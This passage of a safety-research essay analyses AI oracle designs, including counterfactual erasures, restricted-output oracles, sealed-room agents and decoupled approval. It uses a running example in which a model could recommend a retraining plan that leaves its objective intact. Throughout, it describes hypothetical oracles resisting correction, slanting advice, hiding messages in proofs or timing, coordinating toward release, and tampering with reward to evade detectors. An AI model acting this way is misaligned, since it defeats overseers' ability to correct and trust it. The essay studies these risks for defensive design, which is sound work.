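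Rubi and Johannes conclude that acausal reasoning can undo the benefit of episodic reward. They hope that training will favour causal reasoning, because outcomes in the training data do not depend on the oracle's predictions. But a capable acausal reasoner would give the same answers on that data, so we could not use good results there to determine which kind of reasoning the oracle uses.

Critics have also described a stranger scenario that requires only causal reasoning from the oracle. After an answer is erased but before it is scored, a hostile AI takes over the scoring system. It gives full marks to any oracle whose answer would have led people, had they read it, to build the hostile AI sooner. An oracle that expects this has a reason to write such an answer. The scenario requires a hostile AI to seize power before the answer is scored, and then to reward help it never received. This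 is far-fetched for a forecast three months ahead, but it gives overseers a reason to prefer questions that resolve quickly.

### Asking again after an erasure

After an erasure, the engineers have three months of work to do without advice, and they will be tempted to ask the model again because it is still available. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle might anticipate the second request.

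Suppose two oracles answer the same question about F, and let E₁ and E₂ be the events that their respective answers are erased. The overseers want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), which includes the effects of people reading the second oracle's answer.

The invented company from the simulation earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p. Suppose the draw erases one answer in ten, and users who lose an answer ask a second oracle once. The second oracle answers 6, because nobody asks again if that answer is erased too. Nine times in ten, people read the 6 and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62, compared with the 6 the company earns if nobody reads any forecast.

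If users keep asking identical oracles until they can read an answer, a forecast is always published before the outcome occurs. The oracles then all answer 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that erasures were supposed to rule out.

The same thing can happen with the eight plans. Earlier, an oracle that honestly named Plan 2, with probability 0.6, earned 0.36 on average after an erasure. If the engineers then ask again, read the second answer and follow it nine times in ten, the first answer can earn 0.9², or 0.81, for any plan that the second answer also names, including Plan 5. The score no longer favours the plan that careful study would have picked.

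Engineers could make this mistake without repeating a question word for word. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to everything and so to ask the same question in other words. They add that answers to different questions can be logically connected, so a reply about each plan's side effects could reveal most of what an erased recommendation contained. Hubinger's version is especially vulnerable because it lets people consult the oracle on other questions while they write their own answer.

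A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested letting the oracle assume that all its future answers will also go unread, so that repeated questions would not be a concern. The author replied that if each erasure has probability ε, n erasures in a row have probability εⁿ. If one answer in ten is erased, the chance of five erasures in a row is 1 in 100,000. The overseers in that unlikely world would also be very frustrated, and their frustration would shape every forecast. The author preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on asking again, though this leaves even fewer cases to learn from.

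A simpler remedy is to make one random draw per decision instead of one per question. If the draw erases the advice on the eight plans, the system withholds every answer about them until the engineers have chosen. This requires no new theory, because Armstrong and O'Rourke already allow several questions within one erasure. But the managers must follow the rule even when the project is late and they could easily ask another model.

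### When another oracle publishes

Overseers who ask only once can still get a self-confirming answer if someone else also has an oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI laboratories that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts on the assumption that nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. Rubi and Johannes argue, without a formal proof, that the only stable outcome is a pair of self-confirming answers.

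In the example of the invented company, an oracle that expects its rival to publish 6 will answer 7.8. A rival that expects 7.8 will answer 8.88, an oracle that expects 8.88 will answer about 9.53, and the answers climb towards 10.5. Each erasure scheme works as designed, but neither oracle predicts what would happen without forecasts.

When several answers would be self-confirming, the result can depend on an arbitrary starting point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld and three co-authors, describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. Readers react to the forecast, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be correct if announced. If two newspapers' counterfactual oracles reply to each other's forecasts, a first guess slightly below 60 per cent leads them down to 10, and one slightly above leads them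 up to 90. Both end points have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10 per cent, where the bank probably survives.

For the retraining decision, the rival oracle might belong to another team in the same company. If the safety team and the product team consult separate models, each model may learn to forecast engineers who have read the other's advice. One shared draw solves this, because an erasure then withholds both answers. Separate companies would have to coordinate their draws and agree on which systems count as oracles. Rubi and Johannes note that many existing systems make forecasts, and that people start self-fulfilling prophecies without any machine.

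They also consider an oracle that forecasts a world in which it does not exist. People in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle. To rule that out, the oracle would have to forecast a world where oracles are impossible, and nobody knows how to train it to do so, since no real case could supply a score. Such a world might also be too different from ours for the forecasts to be useful. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that never learns from the consequences of its own answers, but they likewise leave the interaction of several predictors to future work.

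Heitzig's ranges remove the oracle's choice among self-confirming answers, but they can be too wide to help. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. Under his even-handed rule, the oracle reports the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the founder learns very little.

### Can a better scoring rule repair the damage?

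Once a published answer can affect an outcome used for scoring, the theory that justified proper scoring rules no longer applies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes the theory's assumption, from a 1956 paper by McCarthy, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. Several researchers have since looked for rules that work without this assumption.

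Oesterheld and his co-authors find that the problem is typical. If the effect of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and at random, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. The researchers also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, scoring forecasts with a version of squared error. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

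For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts can move the outcome can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the rule must penalize mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than mistakes at others, so a model trained with it might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when a question has three or more outcomes, and a question about eight plans has eight. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that removes the gain from manipulation, in a model that allows for audits.

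Oesterheld and his co-authors do find training procedures that lead to accurate forecasts, such as repeatedly retraining the forecaster while treating each round's outcomes as fixed. The forecaster then has no incentive to prefer one self-confirming answer over another. This helps substantially with share prices but much less with the eight plans, where "You will choose Plan 5" could be perfectly accurate because the engineers believed it.

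The engineers could also ask for the probability that Plan 2 would remove the fault if they used it, then ask the same about Plan 5. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that specifying people's reaction in the question stops the forecast from affecting the outcome through that reaction, but lets the forecaster influence which action people take.

Suppose Plan 2 would succeed with probability 0.6 and Plan 5 with probability 0.1, and the engineers run whichever plan gets the higher forecast. If the oracle forecasts honestly, they run Plan 2, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.24. If it falsely gives Plan 2 a probability of 0.05, they run Plan 5, and its expected squared error falls to 0.09. The false forecast is never tested because the engineers don't run Plan 2. Armstrong's suggestion of running two randomly chosen plans after an erasure avoids this, because the oracle's forecasts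 then don't affect which plans the engineers try.

### An oracle that knows people will read it

Even with a sealed scorer and no leaks, training might produce either of two kinds of oracle. The first, which Rubi and Johannes call consequence-blind, ignores any connection between its answer and the world. The second could be just as good at forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer, while knowing that people probably will read it. Rubi and Johannes compare the second kind to someone whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. That person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress the friends.

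The oracle that knows about its readers cannot tell which answers will be randomly erased, so regularly slanting its answers will lower its score, and training should correct this. But it could slant a single answer that matters to it, such as one about its own retraining. If one answer in a hundred is erased and scored, that answer has a 1 per cent chance of being scored. It could also slant anything the scorer ignores, such as the wording.

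Blindness would be safer, but designers would have to remove a fact from the model's knowledge or keep it out of the training data, and the model might still work out its situation from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. Rubi and Johannes offer one reason for hope, which is that a model that reports its estimated probabilities has less to compute than one that also works out which report would score best, and both earn the same score in training. Suppose an event would have an 80 per cent chance of happening if the model announced 80, and a 30 per cent chance if it announced 30. A model that maximises its score would announce 80 because the outcome would then be easier to predict, while a model that only reports its estimates would have no such preference.

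Replacing real erasures with imagined ones creates another difficulty, because P(F | E) = P(F and E) / P(E) is undefined when P(E) is zero. Real erasures avoid this because E sometimes happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends asking an AI what would happen if its output had no influence, but warns that any probability could appear valid when this condition contradicts the training data. As a precaution, it proposes having a second copy of the AI assess whether revealing the answer would do harm.

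Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Before training, some fraction of each group is dangerous, and R is the largest such fraction. If training can multiply that fraction by at most C, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but don't measure them. Their argument for a small R concerns harms that require very large errors or many coordinated ones, and slanting one forecast about eight plans may require neither.

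The design also doesn't filter what people read. An untrained oracle tries many different answers, and people read nearly all of them, so critics worry that it could produce a harmful message by chance. Defenders reply that a random string has almost no chance of persuading anyone to release an AI, and that nothing in the reward favours such messages. That reply is convincing for an oracle with no prior training, but a language model has already learned from human text, some of it manipulative, and may slant its answers from the beginning.

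Erasures would correct that habit slowly, because only erased cases carry information. If one answer in a hundred is erased, naming Plan 2 earns an average of 0.0036 over all cases and naming Plan 5 earns 0.0001, a difference that noise could easily hide from a learner. Critics add that the zero reward for every published answer could mislead the learner. The remedy is to skip the published answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their simulation, and to train the oracle on past decisions before anyone relies on it.

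A search for tests of this design on language models found none. The experimental evidence for it is still Armstrong and O'Rourke's small simulation.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between taking one box or two in each of five rounds. An AI predicted each choice, and people saw afterwards whether it had been right. Its predictions followed a fixed policy, regardless of what people did. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds because people changed their behaviour, but there was no such rise when it always predicted one. An oracle that ignores the effects of its answers could therefore still influence its readers and appear more accurate than it is. To measure how well it forecasts, overseers should count only the erased cases.

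## How much does it help to limit what the AI can say?

Erasures yield few scored cases, because nobody may read the answers that earn reward. A second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what an answer can contain. The overseers list the permitted answers before they ask anything, and the oracle picks one and outputs nothing else. In the most extreme version, the list holds only "yes" and "no".

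The list works by leaving out any answer that would persuade people to release the oracle. For overseers who want more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. They don't say how to estimate this, and they accept that overseers may have to use a much smaller list than they would like because of uncertainty. Reward must also be episodic, or the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

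### What fits in three bits

A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so k bits can select among 2ᵏ answers. Choosing one of eight plans takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. With a vocabulary of 1,024 (2¹⁰) words, each word can carry up to 10 bits, so a 300-word reply could carry up to 3,000 bits.

A three-bit plan number leaves no room for flattery, threats or a selective account of side effects. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that such limits matter. The AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters once it had to write at roughly human length and speed. They tested nothing nearly as short as a plan number, but one should persuade people even less.

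The limit weakens when questions are linked, meaning the oracle can gain from the combined effect of several answers. If each answer carries k bits, the answers to n linked questions carry nk bits. For example, ten choices among eight plans carry 30 bits, enough to select one of about a billion sequences. Overseers should also release each answer after a fixed delay, because an oracle that chooses when to reply could send extra bits through its timing.

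### The oracle can still pick Plan 5

Three bits are exactly enough to name the plan that leaves the model's objective almost untouched. The permitted list protects people from messages that are dangerous to read, but the answer "5" does its damage when the engineers carry out Plan 5. They could remove Plan 5 from the list if they knew what it did, but they need help to find that out.

So the safety of the design depends partly on who wrote the list. If all eight plans would repair the model's objective, the worst choice wastes some time and money, but if one of them would not, a self-interested model could avoid correction by choosing it. The model may also have influenced the list before anyone asked it to choose. If the engineers let it propose the plans, or drafted them from its account of what went wrong, it could have steered them before its output was limited.

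The reward matters just as much. If the engineers score the choice as soon as they read it, a flattering oracle will choose the plan they hope for, even if it can't write any text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to running language models, makes a similar point about restricting output to a fixed template, or schema: "Schema fixes shape. It does not fix intent." The template guarantees that the model selects a valid software function, but it doesn't change which one.

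Armstrong and O'Rourke pay the oracle for results instead. Their example asks which company's shares will perform best over the next week, and the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of permitted answers and r(o) is the final rank of the one the oracle chose. With eight plans, the best would earn 1, the third best 5/7 and the worst 0. They add that overseers need not state what they mean by "best", because a capable oracle can work out what they will reward. This makes the design more flexible, but an oracle that can predict the judges' standards can also predict what they will overlook.

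### Questions that survive being answered

People read the oracle's choice before the outcome is known, so the oracle can still give a self-confirming answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore look for questions that are "top answer preserving". Let ∅ be a blank answer, which the list must include. A question has this property if

argmax 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax 𝔼[R(o′)]

where each argmax is the answer o′ on the list with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer in a world where the oracle stays silent, and the right side is the best answer when people read what it chose. If the two match, the oracle gives the same answer that a counterfactual oracle would.

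"Bug Finder", one of the entries in *Contest*, passes this test because reading the oracle's answer doesn't change where the bug is. The oracle names a place in a program and a type of bug, experts search that place, and the oracle gets a larger reward for a more serious bug.

An oracle asked "Which plan will the engineers choose?" can change the choice it is supposed to predict. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 if it names the plan they go on to choose. If it stayed silent, they would choose Plan 2 with probability 0.6 and Plan 5 with probability 0.1. If it names Plan 2, they check the recommendation carefully, because the plan is expensive, and follow it with probability 0.9. If it names Plan 5, they are relieved and follow it with probability 0.95. The oracle therefore has a higher expected reward for naming Plan 5, even though the engineers would have been more likely to choose Plan 2 without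 its answer.

The property permits some influence. If naming Plan 5 raised its probability only to 0.4, Plan 2 would remain the best answer and the question would pass. But to know whether a question passes, the engineers have to know how they would react to each possible answer, and people under deadline pressure judge that poorly.

### Two oracles with five bits each

Suppose the overseers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would choose from 32 permitted answers, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations.

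Armstrong and O'Rourke show how limiting two oracles to 32 answers each can fail. The overseers have checked that each answer is safe, but not each of the 1,024 possible pairs. If one pair forms a message that would get both oracles released, and release brings more reward than a correct answer, then each oracle gets the most reward by giving its half of the message. The oracles don't need to communicate, as long as each can work out what the other will do.

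The remedy is to check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second. Suppose engineers want to know which of a program's 1,024 sections contains a serious bug, and the program has 32 files of 32 sections each. The first oracle names a file. The engineers test that file, reward the oracle according to the result, and shut it down before asking a second oracle for the section. Because its reward no longer depends on the second oracle's answer, the first oracle has no reason to prepare half of a dangerous message.

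Splitting an answer into smaller parts works only if someone can check each part separately. If a lock opens only when all ten digits of its combination are right, nobody can check the first five alone. The retraining decision is similar. The engineers could replace the choice among eight plans with three yes-or-no questions, starting with "Is the best plan among the first four?", but they can't score that answer until they have chosen a plan and tried it. So three oracles answering one bit each would have the same opportunity to pick Plan 5 as one oracle answering three bits.

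A single oracle that earns reward across many questions creates the same problem. If the developer corrects its models every month and the oracle optimizes for its total reward, the oracle could recommend twelve repairs over a year that each look reasonable but together leave the original aim in place.

### Judging a recommendation against a random one

Even after the engineers carry out a recommendation, they may not know whether it was good. If they run Plan 2 on the oracle's advice, they see how it turned out but have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also carrying out another option, drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its suggestion did.

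For the retraining decision, the engineers would run the recommended plan on one copy of the model and a randomly chosen alternative on another. Suppose the oracle gets a reward of 1 if they judge its plan better and 0 if they don't. If careful judges would rank Plan 2 first and Plan 5 sixth, Plan 2 beats all seven alternatives and gets 1. Plan 5 beats only two of the seven, so it gets 2/7 on average, or about 0.29. The share-price formula gives the same values, so two retraining runs give the oracle the same incentive, on average, as running all eight.

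The judges can still bias the comparison if they know which plan the oracle recommended. Another entry in *Contest* asks an oracle to find the most underrated comment on a forum, then avoids this problem by showing judges that comment among several random ones without telling them which one the oracle chose. The engineers could similarly remove the labels from the two retrained copies before anyone evaluates them.

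A harder objection in the same thread concerns the entry "Consequentialist", which lets an oracle choose from a list of human-written actions and rewards it according to how good the consequences seem to a group of judges. A commenter points out that the oracle may advise against an action that would stop a hostile AI if it expects that AI to take over the scoring, as in the scenario described earlier. A less extreme version could happen in any software company. If the retrained model helps write the report that compares the plans, the oracle can gain by choosing the plan that will produce the most favourable report. The people and tools that judge the result must therefore not depend on which plan wins. Even then, they can reward only the differences they can detect, which is a problem with Plan 5 because it is good at passing tests.

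Overseers can reduce the stakes by asking an oracle AI what to examine instead of what to do. In the entry "Plan Criticism", people list possible objections to a plan and the oracle picks one. They also pick one at random, spend a set period thinking about both, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. An oracle that wanted to protect the plan could direct people to a trivial objection, but they would lose only the time they spent on it. The random draw might still lead them to the serious one.

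### Between a single choice and free text

If a plan number alone gives overseers too little information, they can allow somewhat longer answers. The table gives the capacity of several formats they might use for the eight plans.

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One plan out of eight | 8 | 3 |
| All eight plans in order | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| A chance of success for each plan, in steps of 10 per cent | 214 million | 27.7 |
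| Pointers to three of 1,024 training records | 1.07 billion | 30 |
| A form with five yes-or-no boxes for each plan | 1.1 trillion | 40 |
| 300 words from a vocabulary of 1,024 | 2³⁰⁰⁰ | 3,000 |

A ranking shows the engineers what the oracle would choose if their first option fell through. Numerical forecasts let them compare the probabilities it gave with what happened over many decisions. A fixed form makes it cover the same points for every plan, so it can't describe the side effects of seven plans at length and dismiss those of Plan 5 in one line.

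Any freedom in how the oracle fills in a form lets it send extra information. When a commenter on *Contest* suggested that formal mathematical proofs would be safe to read, another replied that he could easily hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. A third proposed requiring the shortest proof of each theorem, which would leave the oracle fewer choices. Similarly, requiring the oracle to list its three training records in numerical order removes about 2.6 bits that it could have sent through their arrangement.

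The number of bits an AI can send is a poor measure of safety on its own. Three pointers to training records carry ten times as many bits as a plan number, but the engineers can open the records and read them, whereas they have no quick way to check a plan number.

An experiment at Google DeepMind supports the use of pointers to evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences correctly, but only 60.5 per cent of the 280 on which it was least confident. The majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3 per cent of those 280.

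The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's output to help with the difficult sentences. Showing its verdict, explanation and confidence led to over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines this as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or leaving it a decision it should not make. Showing only search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people with this evidence judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the people had no help.

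As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. The AI in this experiment also had nothing to gain from a wrong verdict. An adviser that favoured Plan 5 could select true records that made the plan look good, much as Armstrong's valet could decide the will by choosing photographs. Engineers who accept pointers should therefore read some records that the oracle didn't choose.

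Warning readers about an AI adviser seems to achieve less than changing what it says. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 participants saw a flattering AI with one of three warning labels or none. The two more explicit labels made people see the AI as less objective, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

### Free text in a sealed room

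Designers can allow much longer answers if the AI gains nothing from their effects outside the conversation. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text of bounded length on a screen, and the operator types replies and assigns rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward. The agent maximises reward for the current episode only, so by the time its words can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it is maximising.

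Retraining would happen after the door opens, so this agent would have no self-interested reason to recommend Plan 5, but it could still gain by flattering the operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They consider this failure tolerable because people can discover the mistake and adjust the system. Their reply is weaker when the operator is choosing a correction, because Plan 5 would remove the evidence that it was a mistake.

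A proposed variant scores the agent on the operator's forecasts instead of the operator's approval. After the conversation, the operator states a probability c that some event will happen. The agent later scores log(c) if it happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't. Suppose the event is that engineers find the old fault again within a year of using Plan 5, and they do find it. If the agent's explanation raised the operator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent's score rises from −0.69 to −0.11. If the explanation reassured the operator and lowered the estimate to 0.1, the score falls to −2.30. Misleading the operator therefore lowers the agent's score, provided the engineers eventually find out what happened. The sealed room is still necessary, because an agent free to act outside it could improve its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

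Cohen and colleagues prove that their agent will probably eventually lose any incentive to affect the outside world. The proof assumes that an accurate model of the room takes less memory than one that also tracks outside events during an episode. It doesn't cover the agent's behaviour early in training, and building the agent would take far too much computation.

### What a fixed format costs in accuracy

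Restricting a model's output can also make its answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems. The models either answered freely or used one of four fixed formats, such as JSON, a standard layout for data. Merely asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average.

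How much a required format reduces accuracy seems to depend on how difficult the task is for the model. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems with or without JSON. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent with JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop. Its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 60 to 10 per cent when it had to submit its answer directly through a software form, without writing down any reasoning first.

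Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to asking the model for a format, and less to software that blocks output outside that format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite for three models, one of which lost 25.3 points when software enforced the format. Fan cites an analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

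Fan recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely before putting its answer into the required format, and so did Lee and colleagues. An oracle choosing among eight plans could likewise write thousands of words of reasoning before naming one. But if the engineers read that reasoning before they decide, the oracle is no longer limited to three bits, so they would have to keep it sealed until after the decision.

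These experiments measured accuracy on problems with known answers, and none gave the model an incentive to answer incorrectly. They therefore show how much a restricted format reduces accuracy, but not how much steering it prevents.

### What the overseers give up

The greatest loss from limiting what an AI can say is its explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged an AI's answers to difficult exam questions. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted it 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 66.0 per cent for those who also read an argument for it. Leaving out the argument therefore made the AI less persuasive, but it did not make people better judges. Those who saw only the answer judged its correctness accurately 53.8 per cent of the time, barely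 better than a coin toss, compared with 58.3 per cent for those who read the argument. With 25 people in each group, a gap of a few points could easily be chance. Still, engineers who receive only the number 5 have little to help them notice that something is wrong with it.

A fixed list also prevents the oracle from offering anything new. If the best repair combines the data from Plan 2 with the training method from Plan 7, the oracle cannot propose it. Nor can it point out that all eight plans rest on the same mistake. The engineers can add "none of these" to the list, which lets the oracle convey a fraction of a bit more information, but they would then have to find the better plan themselves.

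Limiting an oracle to picking a number also prevents it from clarifying the question. An engineer who asks for the "best" plan may mean the one most likely to change the model's objective, while the oracle's reward is based on test results six months later. A human adviser would ask which was meant, but the oracle can't, and a follow-up question from the engineer gives it three more bits of output.

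## Can training stop rewarding an AI for influencing its overseers?

An adviser that writes freely will influence the people who read its answers, but developers can still try to train it so that this influence is not rewarded. By the causal-path test, the retraining case has two paths from influence to reward, one through the model's later tasks and one through the score the engineers give its answer.

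Four methods from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, are meant to block one or both of these paths. All four let the adviser explain itself at any length and allow people to read every answer.

### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with a supervisor who scores each action by how much they approve of it. The score covers everything the supervisor expects the action to lead to, so the system can pick the action with the highest score at each step and gains nothing by arranging higher scores for later. But an action can still corrupt its own score, because the score arrives after the action has taken effect.

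The system could describe each action and wait for a score before acting, but then a person would have to be present at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. Each training step works as follows.

1. The system draws an action a from its policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses among actions, and carries it out.
2. It draws another action k from the same policy, independently of a. This is the query.
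3. The supervisor scores the query, even if nobody ever carries it out.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to that score.

The update is

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

where θ stands for the system's adjustable parameters, α for a small step size and d for the score that reaches the system, including any tampering. π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in situation s, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make k more likely. Ordinary training on approval uses the same formula with k = a.

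Suppose a model can either repair a program or edit the scoring software so that it adds 10 to every score. The supervisor, who doesn't realise what the edit does, would give the repair a 6 and the edit a 4. In ordinary training the repair earns 6 and the edit earns 4 + 10 = 14, so the model learns to edit the scoring software.

Under decoupled approval, suppose the model chooses each action half the time. When the supervisor judges the repair, the model receives 6 if it just made the repair and 16 if it just made the edit, an average of 11. When the supervisor judges the edit, the model receives 4 and 14 in the same two cases, an average of 9. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so the repair still averages 2 points more than the edit, and training makes the repair more common.

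Uesato and colleagues prove this for any tampering that adds the same amount to every score. If c is the amount added, tampering contributes 𝔼[c] · 𝔼[∇ log π(k | s)] to the average update. The contribution splits into two averages because the system draws the query independently of the tampering action. The second average is zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so an equal push in favour of every action cancels out. This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the tampering.

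They also adapted Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. This version needs a correction because the system updates its estimates for some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the system can still learn to tamper even though it draws the two actions independently.

### Apples and movable scores

To test the method, the researchers needed a world in which an agent could interfere with its own feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D environment that stores the agent's score as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change its score by pushing or throwing the blocks. The blocks can also stand for a human supervisor. The paper gives the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because the user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy.

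In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each and could open a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
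|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for the version without Q-learning. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent of episodes. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from replacing long-run reward with approval, and decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained. Agents trained on approval of their own actions stopped looking for blocks but still used blocks that happened to be on their route.

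The detector had caught every tampering episode of an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But when the researchers trained an agent against it, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without being detected. Training a model against a test for slanted advice may likewise teach it to give overseers slanted advice that passes the test.

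With decoupling, the agent scored 13.7 in this game, slightly below the 14.8 it scored with secure rewards. Decoupling would probably be harder for human supervisors, who would have to judge actions that nobody took and imagine the consequences. They would also have to judge a great many of them, since Uesato and colleagues trained their agents for roughly 100 million steps. In those experiments, the scores came from a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards, and no human supervisor took part. The agents were also neural networks, but not language models.

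### When persuasion favours one plan

The proof covers uniform corruption, which shifts every score by the same amount. An overseer who has just read a good argument for Plan 5 gives only that plan a higher score, so the corruption is targeted.

Suppose the engineers would score a recommendation of Plan 2 at 6 and a recommendation of Plan 5 at 4 if nobody had tried to persuade them. The adviser argues well for Plan 5, and engineers who have read its argument add 10 points to Plan 5 and nothing to Plan 2. Let p be the probability that the adviser recommends Plan 5. Under decoupled approval, Plan 5 receives an average score of 4 + 10p when it is the query, and Plan 2 receives 6. Training favours Plan 5 whenever p is above 0.2. More generally, if Plan 2 deserves a lead of g points and persuasion adds b points to Plan 5, training favours Plan 5 when

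p · b > g.

Decoupling still helps here, because ordinary training would favour Plan 5 by 14 to 6 at any value of p. With decoupling, an adviser will argue for Plan 5 less and less if it rarely does so at the start, and more and more if it often does. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the score of queries about that same action, and they suspect their method can still work where such actions are rare. The calculation supports this, but a language model that has already learned to please people may start above the threshold.

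Engineers also remember what they read. If p is 0.1 and the same engineers have read ten earlier recommendations, the chance that at least one argued for Plan 5 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one such argument is enough to persuade them permanently, Plan 5's average score as a query is about 10.5, even though p is well below the threshold. The developer could avoid this by having queries scored by engineers who have not read the adviser's recommendations.

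Separate judges don't solve the problem if the query is a persuasive text. A supervisor can score "throw the block" without being hit by the block, but has to read an argument to score it, and could be persuaded by it. Showing the judges only the plan number from each query would protect them from the argument, but then training wouldn't reward the adviser for explaining its choice well.

### Ignoring reward that comes from changed opinions

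*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that doesn't depend on how persuasion changes the scores. Designers first mark part of the world as delicate, meaning it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are one example, and the engineers' opinions of the eight plans could be another. Training then counts only the reward an action would earn if it had no effect on the delicate part.

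Let U be the total reward and Z the delicate part of the world. Z_a is how Z would develop after action a, and Z_ā is how it would develop after some default action ā. Ordinary training chooses a to maximise 𝔼[U(a, Z_a)], while a path-specific objective replaces this with

𝔼[U(a, Z_ā)].

In the retraining case, the default action could be a bare list of the plans in numerical order. If the engineers would score Plan 5 at 4 after reading the list and at 14 after reading the adviser's argument, training uses the 4, even though the argument raised only that plan's score.

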